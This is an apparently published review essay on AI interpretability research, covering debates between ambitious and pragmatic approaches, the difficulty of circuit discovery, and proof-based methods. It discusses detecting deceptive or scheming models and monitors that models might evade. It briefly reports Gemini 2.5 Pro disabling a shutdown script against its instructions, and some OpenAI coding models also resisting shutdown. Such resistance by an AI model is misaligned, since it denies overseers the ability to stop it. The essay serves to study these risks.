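He wants an "MRI for AI", a check-up with a high probability of finding tendencies to lie or seek power, along with a model's other weaknesses. He said he would bet strongly that interpretability research would make this possible within five to ten years. But he worried that this would be too late, because he thought AI systems equivalent to "a country of geniuses" might arrive in 2026 or 2027. Anthropic therefore set a goal that by 2027 "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems".

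The scan would have to remain independent of training. Amodei compares it to a test set, the examples that engineers hold back to check whether a model has learned. If engineers trained a model until its scan looked healthy, they might only teach it to produce healthy-looking scans. He advises them to be very reluctant to train important models directly on internal readings, and to limit how often they adjust training after seeing a result, because each adjustment leaks a little information about the test. The argument is good, but it implies that an internal method becomes less reliable the more people use it to fix things.

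The 2027 target looks unmet in early December 2026. In its August risk report, Anthropic warns that some kinds of misalignment may appear only in particular contexts and be harder to find than it expects. It would have less reason to give this warning if it could reliably detect most problems. According to Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, the main aim of Anthropic's interpretability team used to be a full understanding of how models work, but over the past year the team has moved towards research that should help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and towards studying models at other levels of abstraction.

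This does not quite abandon the target, which was about diagnosing problems and did not require complete understanding. Lindsey also gives reasons that support Amodei's worry. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the chain of thought of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of an earlier model. If this continues, reading a model's text will reveal less, which is partly why Lindsey's team is developing monitors that read activations.

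### Models as complex systems

In May 2025, a month after Amodei's essay, the magazine AI Frontiers published *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott. They consider a modern AI model a complex system, with huge numbers of parts and countless weak connections between them. Meteorologists do not forecast the weather by following every molecule, and few psychologists explain a decision neuron by neuron. People only assume, they write, that a model reasons in steps a person could understand.

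Their most specific argument is that any explanation short enough for a person to follow must leave things out. The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, and if a paragraph could explain what they do, engineers could presumably build a far smaller model that did the same. A short explanation will tend to omit the edge cases, where much of the danger lies.

Hendrycks and Hiscott are right that no paragraph will explain a whole model, but few people expect one to. An explanation can fill many volumes, as it does for human physiology, and a doctor consults only the part relevant to the patient. It can also omit most of a system and still cover what matters for a given question. The point about edge cases is harder to answer. Researchers at Google DeepMind suspect that networks combine some clear structure, which drives the main features of their behaviour, with a long tail of messy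 rules of thumb that also affect performance. An incomplete explanation might be enough to find dangerous behaviour if that behaviour depends on the clear part, but nobody yet knows whether it does.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also appeal to the record. They list methods that caused excitement and then disappointed people:

- Artificial images that strongly activate a neuron are often too strange to interpret.
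- Some saliency maps barely changed when researchers set layers of the network to random values.
- A neuron in the language model BERT seemed to have a clear meaning until researchers tried a different dataset.
- A months-long study of the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla found components involved in one task, but they explained less once the format of the task changed slightly.
- Sparse autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent.

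They describe the returns as "roughly nonexistent" and want funding to reflect that.

The list contains real failures, but not all of them count against the study of mechanisms. Saliency maps, for instance, do not describe mechanisms. Interpretability researchers found other failures by testing their own claims, as scientists should.

Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend representation engineering, in which researchers look for patterns of activity across many neurons that correspond to something like honesty, and then strengthen or weaken them. This also requires access to a model's internals, and they do not conclude that testing behaviour is enough. They disagree with Amodei about the level at which to study a model, and remark that a real MRI scan does not trace thoughts neuron by neuron either.

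### Why internal evidence can mislead too

Nanda once hoped to reverse-engineer models completely. By July 2025, when he spoke to Wiblin, he saw interpretability as one useful tool among many. In his summary, Wiblin calls the most ambitious version "probably dead". Nanda accepts that a deceptive model could fool its testers, but he rejects the idea that people can be confident in a model once they have interpreted it.

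Interpretability researchers usually understand only part of a model. As Wiblin put it, if they understood 90% of what was going on, any deception could be in the other 10%. A newer model might also deceive in a way that leaves different traces. This makes internal methods better at finding problems than at ruling them out. If a probe detects deception, researchers have something to investigate, but if it detects nothing, they may have built the wrong probe.

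Researchers can misread results even when an experiment works. Nanda's example is a well-known study in which researchers edited a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edit seemed to have replaced the old fact, because the model also gave train directions to Rome when asked how to reach the tower. Later work suggested that the edit had instead added a new signal strong enough to override the old one. When a user mentioned the tower and then asked where Barack Obama was born, the model answered "Rome". The difference matters for safety because developers might believe they have removed dangerous knowledge from a model when they have only masked it.

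Nanda instead proposes combining several imperfect safeguards. In a passage that Henry quotes, Nanda calls interpretability "a layer in a defence-in-depth strategy" and says it adds value as long as it carries some signal and does not fail in the same cases as the other layers. For example, suppose a monitor that reads the chain of thought misses 20% of dangerous actions and a probe misses 40%. If their misses are independent, both fail in only $0.2 \times 0.4 = 8\%$ of cases. But if the probe misses everything the monitor misses, the two together still miss 20%.

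On this view, the value of an internal method depends on how far its errors overlap with those of the other monitor, so a fairly poor method can be worth having and an impressive one may be redundant. That overlap has to be measured, which is harder when a model is trying to evade both monitors than when it makes innocent mistakes.

### Google DeepMind's turn to pragmatic interpretability

On 1 December 2025, Nanda and seven colleagues announced that their team had moved away from ambitious interpretability, which aims to reverse-engineer networks completely or almost completely. They now favoured pragmatic interpretability, which means choosing a problem that matters for the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can match people at most mental work) and using whatever helps to solve it. They urged other researchers who shared their goals to do the same.

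The team was disappointed with the progress of ambitious work, including its own. Sparse autoencoders do not reproduce a model's activations exactly, and this error showed no sign of going away. Larger autoencoders kept finding new concepts in what smaller ones had treated as error. When researchers switch off one component in a network, others may take over part of its job, so the output hardly changes and the component looks less important than it was. Current models also act over long periods, choose words partly at random, use tools and respond to the results, so an explanation of a single pass through the network covers only a small part of their behaviour.

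The team had also learned from how it had measured progress. It spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and at first judged them by how accurately they could reconstruct activations from a small number of features. The error fell, though it stayed well above zero, and nobody knew what the improvement made possible. The team only began to learn what the method was good for when it tested the autoencoders on practical tasks. They were useful for discovering things nobody was looking for, but simpler methods usually worked better when researchers already knew which concept they wanted.

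Google DeepMind therefore recommends starting with a "North Star", an intermediate goal that would really help AGI to go well. Researchers usually cannot test progress towards it directly, because the models that it concerns do not exist yet. They look instead for a proxy task, something measurable on today's models that stands in for the goal. The team's own examples include the following:

| Broader purpose | North Star | Proxy task |
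|---|---|---|
| Judge how well aligned future models are | Stop models acting differently when tested | Suppress such behaviour in a current model that shows it |
| Catch an AI that is scheming | Identify hidden goals in powerful systems | Give a model a secret goal and see if researchers who do not know it can find it |
| Catch an AI that is scheming | Detect deception in future systems | Detect lies that current models tell in natural settings, such as about having faked a test |
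| Control what models learn from training | Stop a model learning from a misleading cue that developers cannot remove | Put the cue in every training example and prevent the model from learning it, without changing the data |

A proxy task is good if success on it would make researchers more confident that they were approaching the North Star. The team warns that any such task can mislead people who optimise for it too hard. A lie detector that only catches a model writing "I should lie now" could get an excellent score and miss every model that lies more carefully. Performance metrics are known to have this weakness, so researchers have to keep asking how the task differs from the goal.

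Researchers may still explore a promising area out of curiosity, but the team aims to check after about two weeks whether they have found anything an objective test can confirm. Such a test can check the researchers' understanding of a model. In one project, researchers compared an ordinary language model with a version trained to reason at length. The two mostly predicted the same next word, and differed mainly at the start of certain sentences, such as those in which the reasoning model wrote "Wait" and changed course. The researchers guessed that the ordinary model could already backtrack but could not identify when to. To test this, they built a hybrid in which the ordinary model wrote the text and the reasoning model only signalled when to backtrack. The hybrid recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance.

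The team also advises researchers to start with simple methods (prompting, probes, steering and reading the chain of thought) and to turn to more complicated techniques only when these fail. It calls this rule method minimalism. The team followed it when studying why Gemini 2.5 Pro seemed to resist being shut down. While solving a series of maths problems, the model sometimes disabled a script that would have switched it off before it finished, even when its instructions asked it to allow the shutdown. Its chain of thought suggested that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When the researchers stated in the prompt that shutdown came first, the model always complied, and they stopped there without analysing its activations.

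That result shows how much black-box methods can reveal when researchers change one thing at a time, as they would in an experiment on internals. It does not settle every such case, and the team acknowledges that another group later found that some of OpenAI's coding models occasionally resisted shutdown despite the same clarification. The Gemini researchers were also able to use the chain of thought because the model's confusion appeared in it.

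The team's most provocative claim is that people should judge ambitious reverse-engineering, like everything else, by what it achieves on tasks. Nanda (2025) was blunter about the Claude Sonnet 4.5 case in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk he gave the next day. He said that the years of work on near-complete understanding had contributed essentially nothing, and that what worked was subtracting the difference in activations between a pair of prompts. The team does not want ambitious work to stop, and admits that it cannot easily tell whether the area has too many people. *Reverse engineering*, a page in an online review of AI safety research, estimates that the equivalent of only 100 to 200 people work in the area full-time.

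### Replies from the ambitious side

Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, replied four days later in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (Gao, 2025), speaking only for himself. He compares two ways of fixing a faulty program. A programmer can make the program print a few values, guess at the problem, and run it again. Or they can use a debugger, a tool that shows the program's internal state, and may discover several false assumptions at once. Gao expects mechanistic understanding to help in the same way when several explanations fit a model's behaviour, for example when it might be scheming.

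Gao also wants knowledge that will still apply after today's models are replaced, since AGI will probably look very different from them. People who make a model behave without knowing why their method worked cannot tell when the method will stop working, much like someone who fixes a computer by changing settings at random until the fault disappears.

Gao partly agrees with Google DeepMind that a field needs feedback, but thinks ambitious work already has it. Researchers can write down an explanation of when a feature is active, predict its activations from the explanation alone, put the predictions into the model, and see whether the model still performs as well. They can test a proposed circuit similarly, by replacing everything outside it with uninformative values. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests, so researchers use weaker ones and try to progress to stricter ones.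 Gao takes this as evidence that there is plenty of room to measure progress. The zero scores are equally consistent with no method ever scoring higher, and Gao admits that full understanding "might not even be possible".

A commenter on Gao's post doubted that the goal was coherent. Models absorb so much of the world's detail that no human could hold it all in mind, the commenter argued. Even a person with plenty of time and only one question to answer about the model would have to rule out hidden structure everywhere, because some other part of the model could interfere and make the answer wrong. And if the aim is only to get better evidence than exists now, it is hard to see how it differs from the pragmatic approach. Another commenter replied that the two differ in how much they could eventually achieve. Once developers act on a signal, they give models an incentive to hide it. A deeper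 understanding might withstand this pressure better and let developers correct the cause of a problem.

One reader of Google DeepMind's post made an older argument, in defence of curiosity. Newton and Darwin, the reader pointed out, could hardly have predicted the uses of their theories, least of all before inventing them, and would have suffered from a rule that work must prove useful within ten years. The team concedes that undirected research might produce the largest breakthroughs, but replies that many researchers already prefer it, so the next person to join the field will probably do more good on other work. This is sensible advice for individuals, but it doesn't help decide how much undirected work the field needs.

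Other critics think that the pragmatic compromise can be self-defeating. Unlike prompting, research on internals requires access to the weights, extra computing power and special tools. If it must also beat simpler methods on a chosen metric, the projects that survive will be those that improved the metric, whether or not anyone learned how the model works. Researchers would take on the extra demands of interpretability without being free to pursue understanding, and would often lose to simpler methods anyway. These critics would rather have people choose openly between understanding a model and improving a metric.

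Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that AI agents equipped with the method that translates activations into text did better than the alternatives at investigating a deliberately misaligned model. But the translator is itself a language model that nobody fully understands, and it might describe a thought that the activations do not contain. The researchers therefore checked their main findings with independent methods. The tool is useful as a source of suspicions, but it does not explain how the audited model works.

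The experiment with the hybrid model shows that Google DeepMind's procedure allows for tests of understanding, so metrics need not displace explanation. But its account of Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic partly supports the critics. Lindsey finds objective tasks useful for checking a result at the end but not particularly helpful along the way. In one project, his team spent a month or two without a clear goal on the vague question of what the "Assistant" character in a chatbot is. They eventually found a direction in the activations that seemed to correspond to that character, and could then ask whether strengthening it made the model harder to jailbreak. A strict two-week limit might have ended the project before they found it. Google DeepMind thinks Lindsey's team can work this freely because it has excellent judgement and early access to new models, where there is a lot left to discover.

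### What would count against each position

Google DeepMind has said most clearly what would change its view. It would welcome any method, however complicated, that verifiably did better on an important proxy task, but a lower approximation error would not count. The obvious example would be a reverse-engineered explanation that revealed a model's hidden goal after prompting, probes and steering had all failed.

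Hendrycks and Hiscott base much of their case on the track record of interpretability research, so better results should change their minds. Those results would have to come from large models and hold up when researchers change the dataset or the task format, since the BERT and Chinchilla findings failed under such changes. Their argument about complexity would be harder to overturn, because they could reply that any successful explanation had missed the edge cases.

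Amodei will lose his bet if no reliable scan exists by 2035. His reason for preferring internal evidence would fail sooner if models turned out to hide their aims from internal monitors as easily as from people who talk to them.

It is less clear when Gao should give up. Years of effort without any progress on the stricter tests would be a bad sign, but he gives no deadline, and one sympathetic commenter wanted to allow ten years plus a great deal of help from AI. *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, an earlier sceptical discussion, proposed a standard suited to such long-term work, that research should either become steadily more useful at some task or come with a clear argument for why it will eventually be useful.

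People who would rely on testing behaviour should change their minds if researchers who examine models' internals repeatedly found dangerous tendencies that skilled testers had missed, even though the testers had as much time and could read the chain of thought. If the testers kept finding the same problems with less effort, the case for examining internals would be much weaker, at least for models that still write down most of their reasoning.

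## What mathematics says about finding mechanisms

Leo Gao, who defends the ambitious programme, admits that nobody may ever fully understand a large network. Part of that question is mathematical. Computer scientists have begun to work out how many steps it takes to search for a circuit, and whether the evidence can single out one circuit. Some have also tried to use a known mechanism to prove facts about a network's performance that would otherwise take far more testing to establish.

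### The cost of searching for a circuit

The smallest version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. Suppose a researcher wants the smallest set of heads that can perform some task with all the others switched off. Each of the 144 heads is either in the set or out of it, so there are

$$2^{144} \approx 2.2 \times 10^{43}$$

sets to test. At a billion tests a second, this would take about $7 \times 10^{26}$ years.

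A problem can have a huge number of candidate solutions and still be easy. A computer can sort a list of 144 numbers almost instantly, without examining most of the more than $10^{249}$ possible orders. How hard it is to find circuits depends on whether a similar shortcut exists.

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, studied this for networks made of MLP layers, with single neurons as the parts. They define a sufficient circuit as a set of neurons that reproduces the network's output by itself, either for one known input or for every possible input. This means $C(x) = M(x)$, where $M$ is the network and $C$ is the circuit. The whole network is trivially sufficient, so researchers look for small circuits. A sufficient circuit is minimal if no smaller set of neurons within it is also sufficient. A minimal circuit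 may not be the smallest sufficient circuit in the network, because a different set with fewer neurons might also be sufficient.

Many of these searches are NP-hard. Computer scientists know of no method for solving NP-hard problems that stays fast in the worst case as the problem grows, and most believe none exists. NP-complete problems are the NP-hard ones for which a computer can check a proposed solution quickly.

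| What the researcher looks for | For known inputs | For all possible inputs |
|---|---|---|
| A sufficient circuit below a given size | NP-complete | Harder still |
| A minimal sufficient circuit below a given size | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| A small set of neurons whose ablation changes the output | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| A small set of neurons that drives the output when patched | NP-complete | NP-hard |
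| A small set of neurons that overlaps every sufficient circuit | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| A sufficient circuit with at least one neuron known to be essential to it | Fast | Unknown |
| Neurons that respond to one set of inputs and not to another | Fast | Unknown |

Accepting an approximate answer often does not help. Adolfi and colleagues ruled out fast methods that always come within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest sufficient circuit, or of the smallest set to ablate or patch. They also ruled out fast methods that always come within whatever percentage the user chooses, and several kinds that may occasionally fail. Whether minimal circuits have good approximations is still an open question. These problems are in general no easier for shallow networks.

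The circuit with one essential neuron, which Adolfi and colleagues call quasi-minimal, is easy to find. A researcher can put the 144 heads in any order and switch off the first 72. If the model still gives the right output, the researcher switches off half of the remaining heads. If not, the researcher switches half of the 72 back on. After about eight tests like this, the researcher has a set of heads that works and knows one head whose removal breaks it. The set may contain dozens of heads that contribute nothing.

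Conmy and colleagues published a popular automated method in 2023 that tries removing a model's components one at a time and leaves out those that make little difference. Because it runs fast, it probably cannot solve the hard problems in general, but Adolfi and colleagues note that it is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits. They think this explains why such circuits often include unnecessary parts and stop matching the model on new inputs.

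### Why the worst case does not settle the typical case

A proof of NP-hardness shows that some networks are hard to analyse. Such proofs usually encode a known hard puzzle in a network's weights, and training may never produce weights like these. Engineers routinely solve large NP-complete problems in scheduling and chip design, because the cases they meet have structure that good software can exploit. Adolfi and colleagues point out that some searches for circuits in neural networks could use the same software.

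They analysed the worst case because nobody knows enough about trained networks to justify a more specific assumption. They accept that real networks might have structure that makes circuits easier to find, but they think the experimental evidence so far suggests otherwise. But that evidence comes from imperfect search methods, so it is hard to tell how much of the difficulty in finding circuits is due to the networks and how much to the methods.

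Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, give some evidence on the other side. Their work starts from a toy network that takes two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each 0 or 1. Its six parts compute

$$v_1 = x_2,\quad v_2 = v_3 = x_1,\quad v_4 = v_5 = x_1 \oplus x_2,\quad v_6 = 0$$

where $\oplus$ is "exclusive or", which gives 1 if its two inputs differ and 0 if they match. The network combines all six parts with the same operation. Two identical terms cancel, so the output is simply $x_2$. The example separates four meanings of "minimal":

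| Kind of circuit | What it guarantees | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | At least one part is essential | $v_1, v_2, v_3, v_4, v_5$ |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single part breaks it | $v_1, v_2, v_3$ |
| Subset-minimal | No smaller set within it works | $v_2, v_4$ |
| Cardinally minimal | No smaller circuit exists anywhere | $v_1$ |

A search that removes one part at a time can get stuck at $\{v_1, v_2, v_3\}$, because it has to remove $v_2$ and $v_3$ together to reach $\{v_1\}$. *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics* reports a related problem, which is that a circuit can meet the widely used formal criteria of faithfulness, completeness and minimality and still contain a smaller circuit that also meets all three.

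Hadad and colleagues proved that the search cannot get stuck in this way if adding parts to a working circuit never breaks it. This holds under some strict tests, which roughly require the circuit to match the network for every input in a continuous region, while the parts outside the circuit take any values they could take on that region or a larger one. The search then needs only one test per part, but each test is a mathematical proof about infinitely many inputs, which shifts much of the computation from the search to the tests.

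The extra computing time was manageable for small image classifiers. On handwritten digits, the usual method of testing circuits on sample images took 0.3 seconds and found circuits of about 13 neurons. Only 19% of these circuits still matched the network under every small pixel change within a set limit. Searching with proofs took about ten minutes and found circuits of about 16 neurons. All of these circuits matched. On photographs of everyday objects, searching with proofs increased the time from a fraction of a second to about 50 minutes and the share of circuits that matched from 47% to 100%.

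In separate runs, the researchers calculated a lower limit on the size of any circuit that could pass. Some of their circuits reached this limit, so they were provably the smallest possible. Finding the smallest circuit in a real network can therefore be easier than in the worst case. But these networks are tiny compared with a language model, and Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that current proof software cannot handle state-of-the-art models.

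### Several explanations for one network

Even unlimited computing power would not guarantee a single answer. The toy network has $2^6 = 64$ sets of parts, and 16 of them reproduce the output perfectly. Five of the 16 are subset-minimal: $v_1$ alone, and the four pairs that combine $v_2$ or $v_3$ with $v_4$ or $v_5$. These circuits suggest either that the network copies $x_2$, or that it mixes $x_1$ into $x_2$ and then removes $x_1$ again.

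Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the available observations are enough to determine it uniquely. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) applies the idea to explanations of networks. A researcher has to choose which questions an explanation should answer, what form it may take and how to measure its errors. The average error of an explanation $e$ is then

$$L(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q}\big[D(\text{network's answer to } q,\; e\text{'s answer to } q)\big]$$

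where $q$ is a question, such as what the network would output if someone fixed one activation at zero, and $D$ measures how far apart the two answers are. The explanation is identifiable if only one candidate has the lowest error, apart from differences that the researcher has agreed to ignore.

Méloux and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*. They trained MLPs to compute logical functions such as "exclusive or", keeping the networks small enough to list and test every candidate explanation. They tried both of the usual approaches. One is to find a circuit that reproduces the behaviour and then interpret it. The other is to start with a candidate algorithm and look for a place in the network that implements it.

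Neither approach gave a unique answer. Several circuits reproduced the behaviour perfectly, and a single circuit had several valid interpretations. When the researchers started from algorithms, more than one passed the causal tests with a perfect score, and the same algorithm could match several places in the network. Breiman had found that many formulas can fit the same data equally well. This study found a similar ambiguity inside networks, even though researchers can see every weight and change any activation.

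A preference for simple explanations helps only sometimes. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) develops criteria of this kind for mechanistic interpretability. In the toy network, simplicity favours $v_1$ but gives no reason to prefer any one of the four pairs, which are all the same size. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports that in experiments by Méloux and colleagues, many incompatible circuits remained even after selection for both faithfulness and small size.

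Some of the ambiguity comes from asking only whether a circuit is enough to produce the output, and it can be reduced by also asking what the rest of the network is doing. In the toy network, $v_1$ produces $x_2$ with everything else switched off, but if a researcher switches off only $v_2$ in the full network, the output is no longer $x_2$. An account that mentions only $v_1$ cannot predict this. Predicting it requires a longer account, in which $v_2$ and $v_3$ cancel each other, as do $v_4$ and $v_5$.

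How much the remaining ambiguity matters depends on what the explanation is for. An explanation is good enough for changing a behaviour if it correctly predicts the effects of the change. Ambiguity matters more when someone wants to know whether a model has a hidden goal, because two explanations could fit every test so far but predict different behaviour in an untested situation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting every explanation that fits, along with a check on whether the same method also finds an "explanation" in an untrained network.

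### Proofs that use a known mechanism

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) found a way to use a performance metric to judge an explanation. They trained 151 small transformers, each with a single attention head, to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. There are $64^4 = 16{,}777{,}216$ possible inputs, few enough for a computer to check them all. On average, the networks were right on 99.92% of the inputs.

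Checking every input proves this figure without requiring an understanding of the network, but the method soon becomes impractical as models grow. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so there are about $6 \times 10^{18}$ possible four-token inputs. A proof for such a model would have to cover many inputs at once, and to do that safely, its writer has to know something about how the model works.

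The mechanism in the small networks is simple. The head attends more to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to into the output. Each increase of 1 in a number multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4. If the largest number is 50 and the next largest is 49, 50 gets about 77% of the attention that the two receive, so the network outputs 50.

Gross and colleagues used this knowledge to shorten the proof. They proved that if a network of this design is right on certain simpler inputs, it must also be right on the original input. The simpler inputs are made from the largest number, the final number and at most one of the others. For the input 50, 20, 35, 10, that means 50, 10 and at most one of 20 and 35. The program therefore needs to consider combinations of only three numbers, of which there are at most $64^3 = 262{,}144$. It also saves work by treating the order of the earlier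 numbers as nearly irrelevant and allowing for the worst order.

Even shorter proofs rely on the head giving little attention to numbers well below the largest. The program can then handle all such numbers together by assuming the most harmful one is present.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Check every input | about $2^{47}$ | 99.92% |
| Consider combinations of three numbers | about $2^{25}$ | 95.3% |
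| Also group the small numbers together | about $2^{21}$ | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder way of bounding sums | about $2^{21}$ | 34.9% |

The second proof takes about four million times fewer operations than checking everything, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. The third takes 16 times fewer operations than the second, but its guarantee is another 25 points lower. The networks' actual accuracy is the same in every row. The guarantee falls when the proof has to assume the worst about whatever the researchers have not explained.

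An explanation can be scored by the length of the proof it makes possible and the accuracy that proof guarantees. A vague or wrong explanation leaves more to assume, so it should lead to a longer proof or a weaker guarantee. Gross and colleagues found that proofs of the same length tended to give better guarantees for networks that fitted the simplified description more closely. However, they did not learn anything fundamentally new about the networks from the proofs.

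*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) used such proofs to compare rival explanations. The networks in the study learn to combine two rearrangements of five objects into a third. There are 120 rearrangements, so the networks have 14,400 possible inputs. Two earlier teams had studied networks trained on this task and described different algorithms. Wu and colleagues could not get a useful guarantee from either description. They found structure that both teams had missed, and with their explanation they could prove at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. This took a third of the time needed to check every input.

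That improves on choosing whichever explanation sounds better, but it does not show that the new explanation is the only possible one, and it leaves more than half of the networks without a guarantee of 95%. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) takes a similar approach to networks that do clock arithmetic. It describes their neurons, which earlier work had treated as a black box, as approximating an area by adding up thin slices.

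### Why the proofs have not reached large models

In these studies, researchers had to write each proof strategy by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) tries to automate this for a language model with 33 million weights that writes simple stories. It uses a crosscoder, which is similar to a sparse autoencoder but describes the activations of many layers with one shared set of features. Anyone with a crosscoder for a model could in principle turn it into a proof about that model. So far the method gives an informative guarantee for a single MLP layer, but not for the whole model.

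The main obstacle, which Gross and colleagues had already met, is that small errors add up. If $\varepsilon_l$ is the largest possible error after layer $l$, then

$$\varepsilon_l \le K_l\,\varepsilon_{l-1} + \delta_l$$

where $K_l$ is the most that the layer can magnify an earlier error and $\delta_l$ is the new error that the description adds. Suppose a model has 12 layers, each of which can double an error and adds 0.01. The limit after the last layer is $0.01 \times (2^{12}-1) \approx 41$, which may be larger than the activations themselves. In practice the errors point in different directions and partly cancel, but a proof cannot rely on this unless someone can show why it happens.

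Some of the error comes from several features affecting the same neuron at once. In crosscoders trained to avoid this, keeping only the strongest feature at each neuron preserved about 60% of an MLP layer's measured contribution, compared with 10% in ordinary crosscoders. The training should make proofs easier, but it also makes the crosscoder somewhat worse at reproducing activations.

Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, proved limits on how far a sparse autoencoder can depart from the language model it describes when words are replaced with synonyms. For GPT-2, the possible error was substantial in every layer and grew in later ones. Special training cut the proven limit by about 90% in one layer, but only two or three of the 20 most active features were certain to stay in the top 20 after the replacements. Some of this instability comes from GPT-2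 itself, since its next-word prediction changed in 21% of cases when a single word was swapped. The proofs cover one layer at a time because the software cannot yet follow all the possible changes through the whole model.

Gross and colleagues suggested giving up certainty and estimating what typically happens. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) at the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, made progress on this in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. Their program uses a network's weights to estimate its average output without running it on any inputs. It starts with statistics of the inputs, such as their averages and how they vary together, and calculates how each layer changes them. They proved that, for wide networks with a fixed number of layers and demanding accuracy targets, this takes less computation than sampling by a factor proportional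 to the width. In experiments on networks with 256 neurons per layer, it sometimes took over a hundred times less.

The advantage grows for rare events, which behavioural tests easily miss. Calculating from the weights could in principle reveal a rare failure before it happens. But these networks had random weights and random inputs, and their layers are easier to describe statistically the wider they are. Training creates structure that this method may not capture, and nobody can write down the statistics of everything people type into a chatbot.

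### A theory of training

Most research on circuits describes a network after training. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), Simon, Kunin and colleagues argue that general laws can explain how networks become what they are. They call the theory they expect "learning mechanics". They compare it to physics, which looks for principles that hold for all matter, and mechanistic interpretability to biology, which can describe the organs of one species in detail.

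Engineers can record every step of training, but millions of weights affect one another in complicated ways. Physicists face a similar problem with gases and solve it by predicting pressure and temperature without following each molecule.

Simon and colleagues offer five kinds of evidence that such a theory is emerging. Mathematicians can solve some simplified networks exactly, such as those whose layers only multiply and add. Others become simpler as their width or depth approaches infinity. Some overall quantities follow short formulas. For example, a language model's loss $L$ falls predictably with the computing power $C$ used to train it, roughly as

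$$L \approx L_\infty + aC^{-\alpha}$$

where engineers estimate the constants from small training runs and use them to plan larger ones. Theorists have also learned how to choose some training settings on a small network and transfer them to a big one. Finally, different networks often develop similar internal representations, which *Zoom In* proposed in 2020 and a good theory would have to explain.

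The evidence supports the claim that parts of training follow laws, and some of these laws are already useful. It gives weaker support to the prediction that a single theory will cover training, representations, weights and performance. Researchers found the scaling formula by experiment, for instance, much as Kepler described the planets' orbits before Newton explained them. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that theory still plays little part in the everyday practice of deep learning.

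If the theory succeeds, it could help people who study circuits predict what they will find in a network before they examine it. It might explain why features take the form they do, or which kinds of structure training tends to produce. That could narrow the search for circuits and give researchers a reason to prefer one of several explanations that fit equally well. Simon and colleagues hope it will also give AI safety work a rigorous foundation.

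But they want their theory to describe broad averages, and they deliberately leave out detail. If someone found the right law about typical networks, a developer could use it to predict how often a certain kind of training produces deceptive models. The developer would still have to examine the model about to be released to learn whether it is deceptive.

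## Tests on systems whose workings are already known

If a method indicates that some group of neurons in a large language model detects lies, researchers can run more tests, but they can't look up what those neurons do, because nobody designed them. It therefore makes sense to try a method first on a system that people already understand, much as a laboratory tries a new blood test on samples from patients with a known diagnosis. The trial may show that the method misses a mechanism that is there, or reports one that is not.

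### Neuroscience on a microprocessor

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied the standard methods of neuroscience to the MOS 6502, a chip that ran the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, an Atari games console. Engineers understand this chip at every level. It reads an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, for example by adding the numbers in two registers (small stores inside the chip). The adder is made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. A good method should recover at least some of this hierarchy.

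An earlier team had removed the chip's casing with acid, photographed the silicon under a microscope and traced the connections of its 3,510 transistors. The resulting simulation was accurate enough to run real games. Jonas and Kording therefore had a complete wiring diagram and a noiseless recording of every part, and they could disable any part. No neuroscientist has all this for a human brain. They treated Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall as three behaviours and simulated ten seconds of each, with nobody playing.

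In the lesion experiment, Jonas and Kording forced one transistor at a time to stay on and checked whether each of three games still drew its first frame. They found 1,560 transistors whose loss stopped all three games, 200 whose loss stopped two, and 186 whose loss stopped only one. The loss of any other transistor made no difference. Each transistor does a small part of some general operation such as addition, and one game may happen to need that part when the others don't. A neuroscientist with only the lesion results might wrongly conclude that some transistors are specific to Donkey Kong. They doubt that the pattern of results would hold for other games.

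The other methods also produced results that looked like findings about a brain:

| Method | Result | What engineers know |
|---|---|---|
| Tuning: compare each transistor's activity with the brightness of the latest pixel | A few transistors respond strongly to particular brightness levels | The five examples shown have no direct connection with brightness |
| Connectivity: sort transistors by their wiring | Several "cell types" | The chip has one physical type of transistor |
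| Influence: test whether past activity in one region helps predict another | In Pitfall, the accumulator (which holds results of arithmetic) does not affect the other registers | It does affect them |
| Summary: reduce all activity to six patterns over time | Some patterns follow the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing | These signals are real, but they do not explain how the chip computes |

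Some of these results are correct. The sorting algorithm grouped together the transistors that store data, and the influence test showed that the registers affect the accumulator. But none of the results would lead a newcomer to the idea of an adder or an instruction. The tuning result is probably the most worrying for people who study neural networks, because they also often start by looking for units that respond to something recognisable. A transistor's activity can follow brightness only because both change from one stage of the game to the next.

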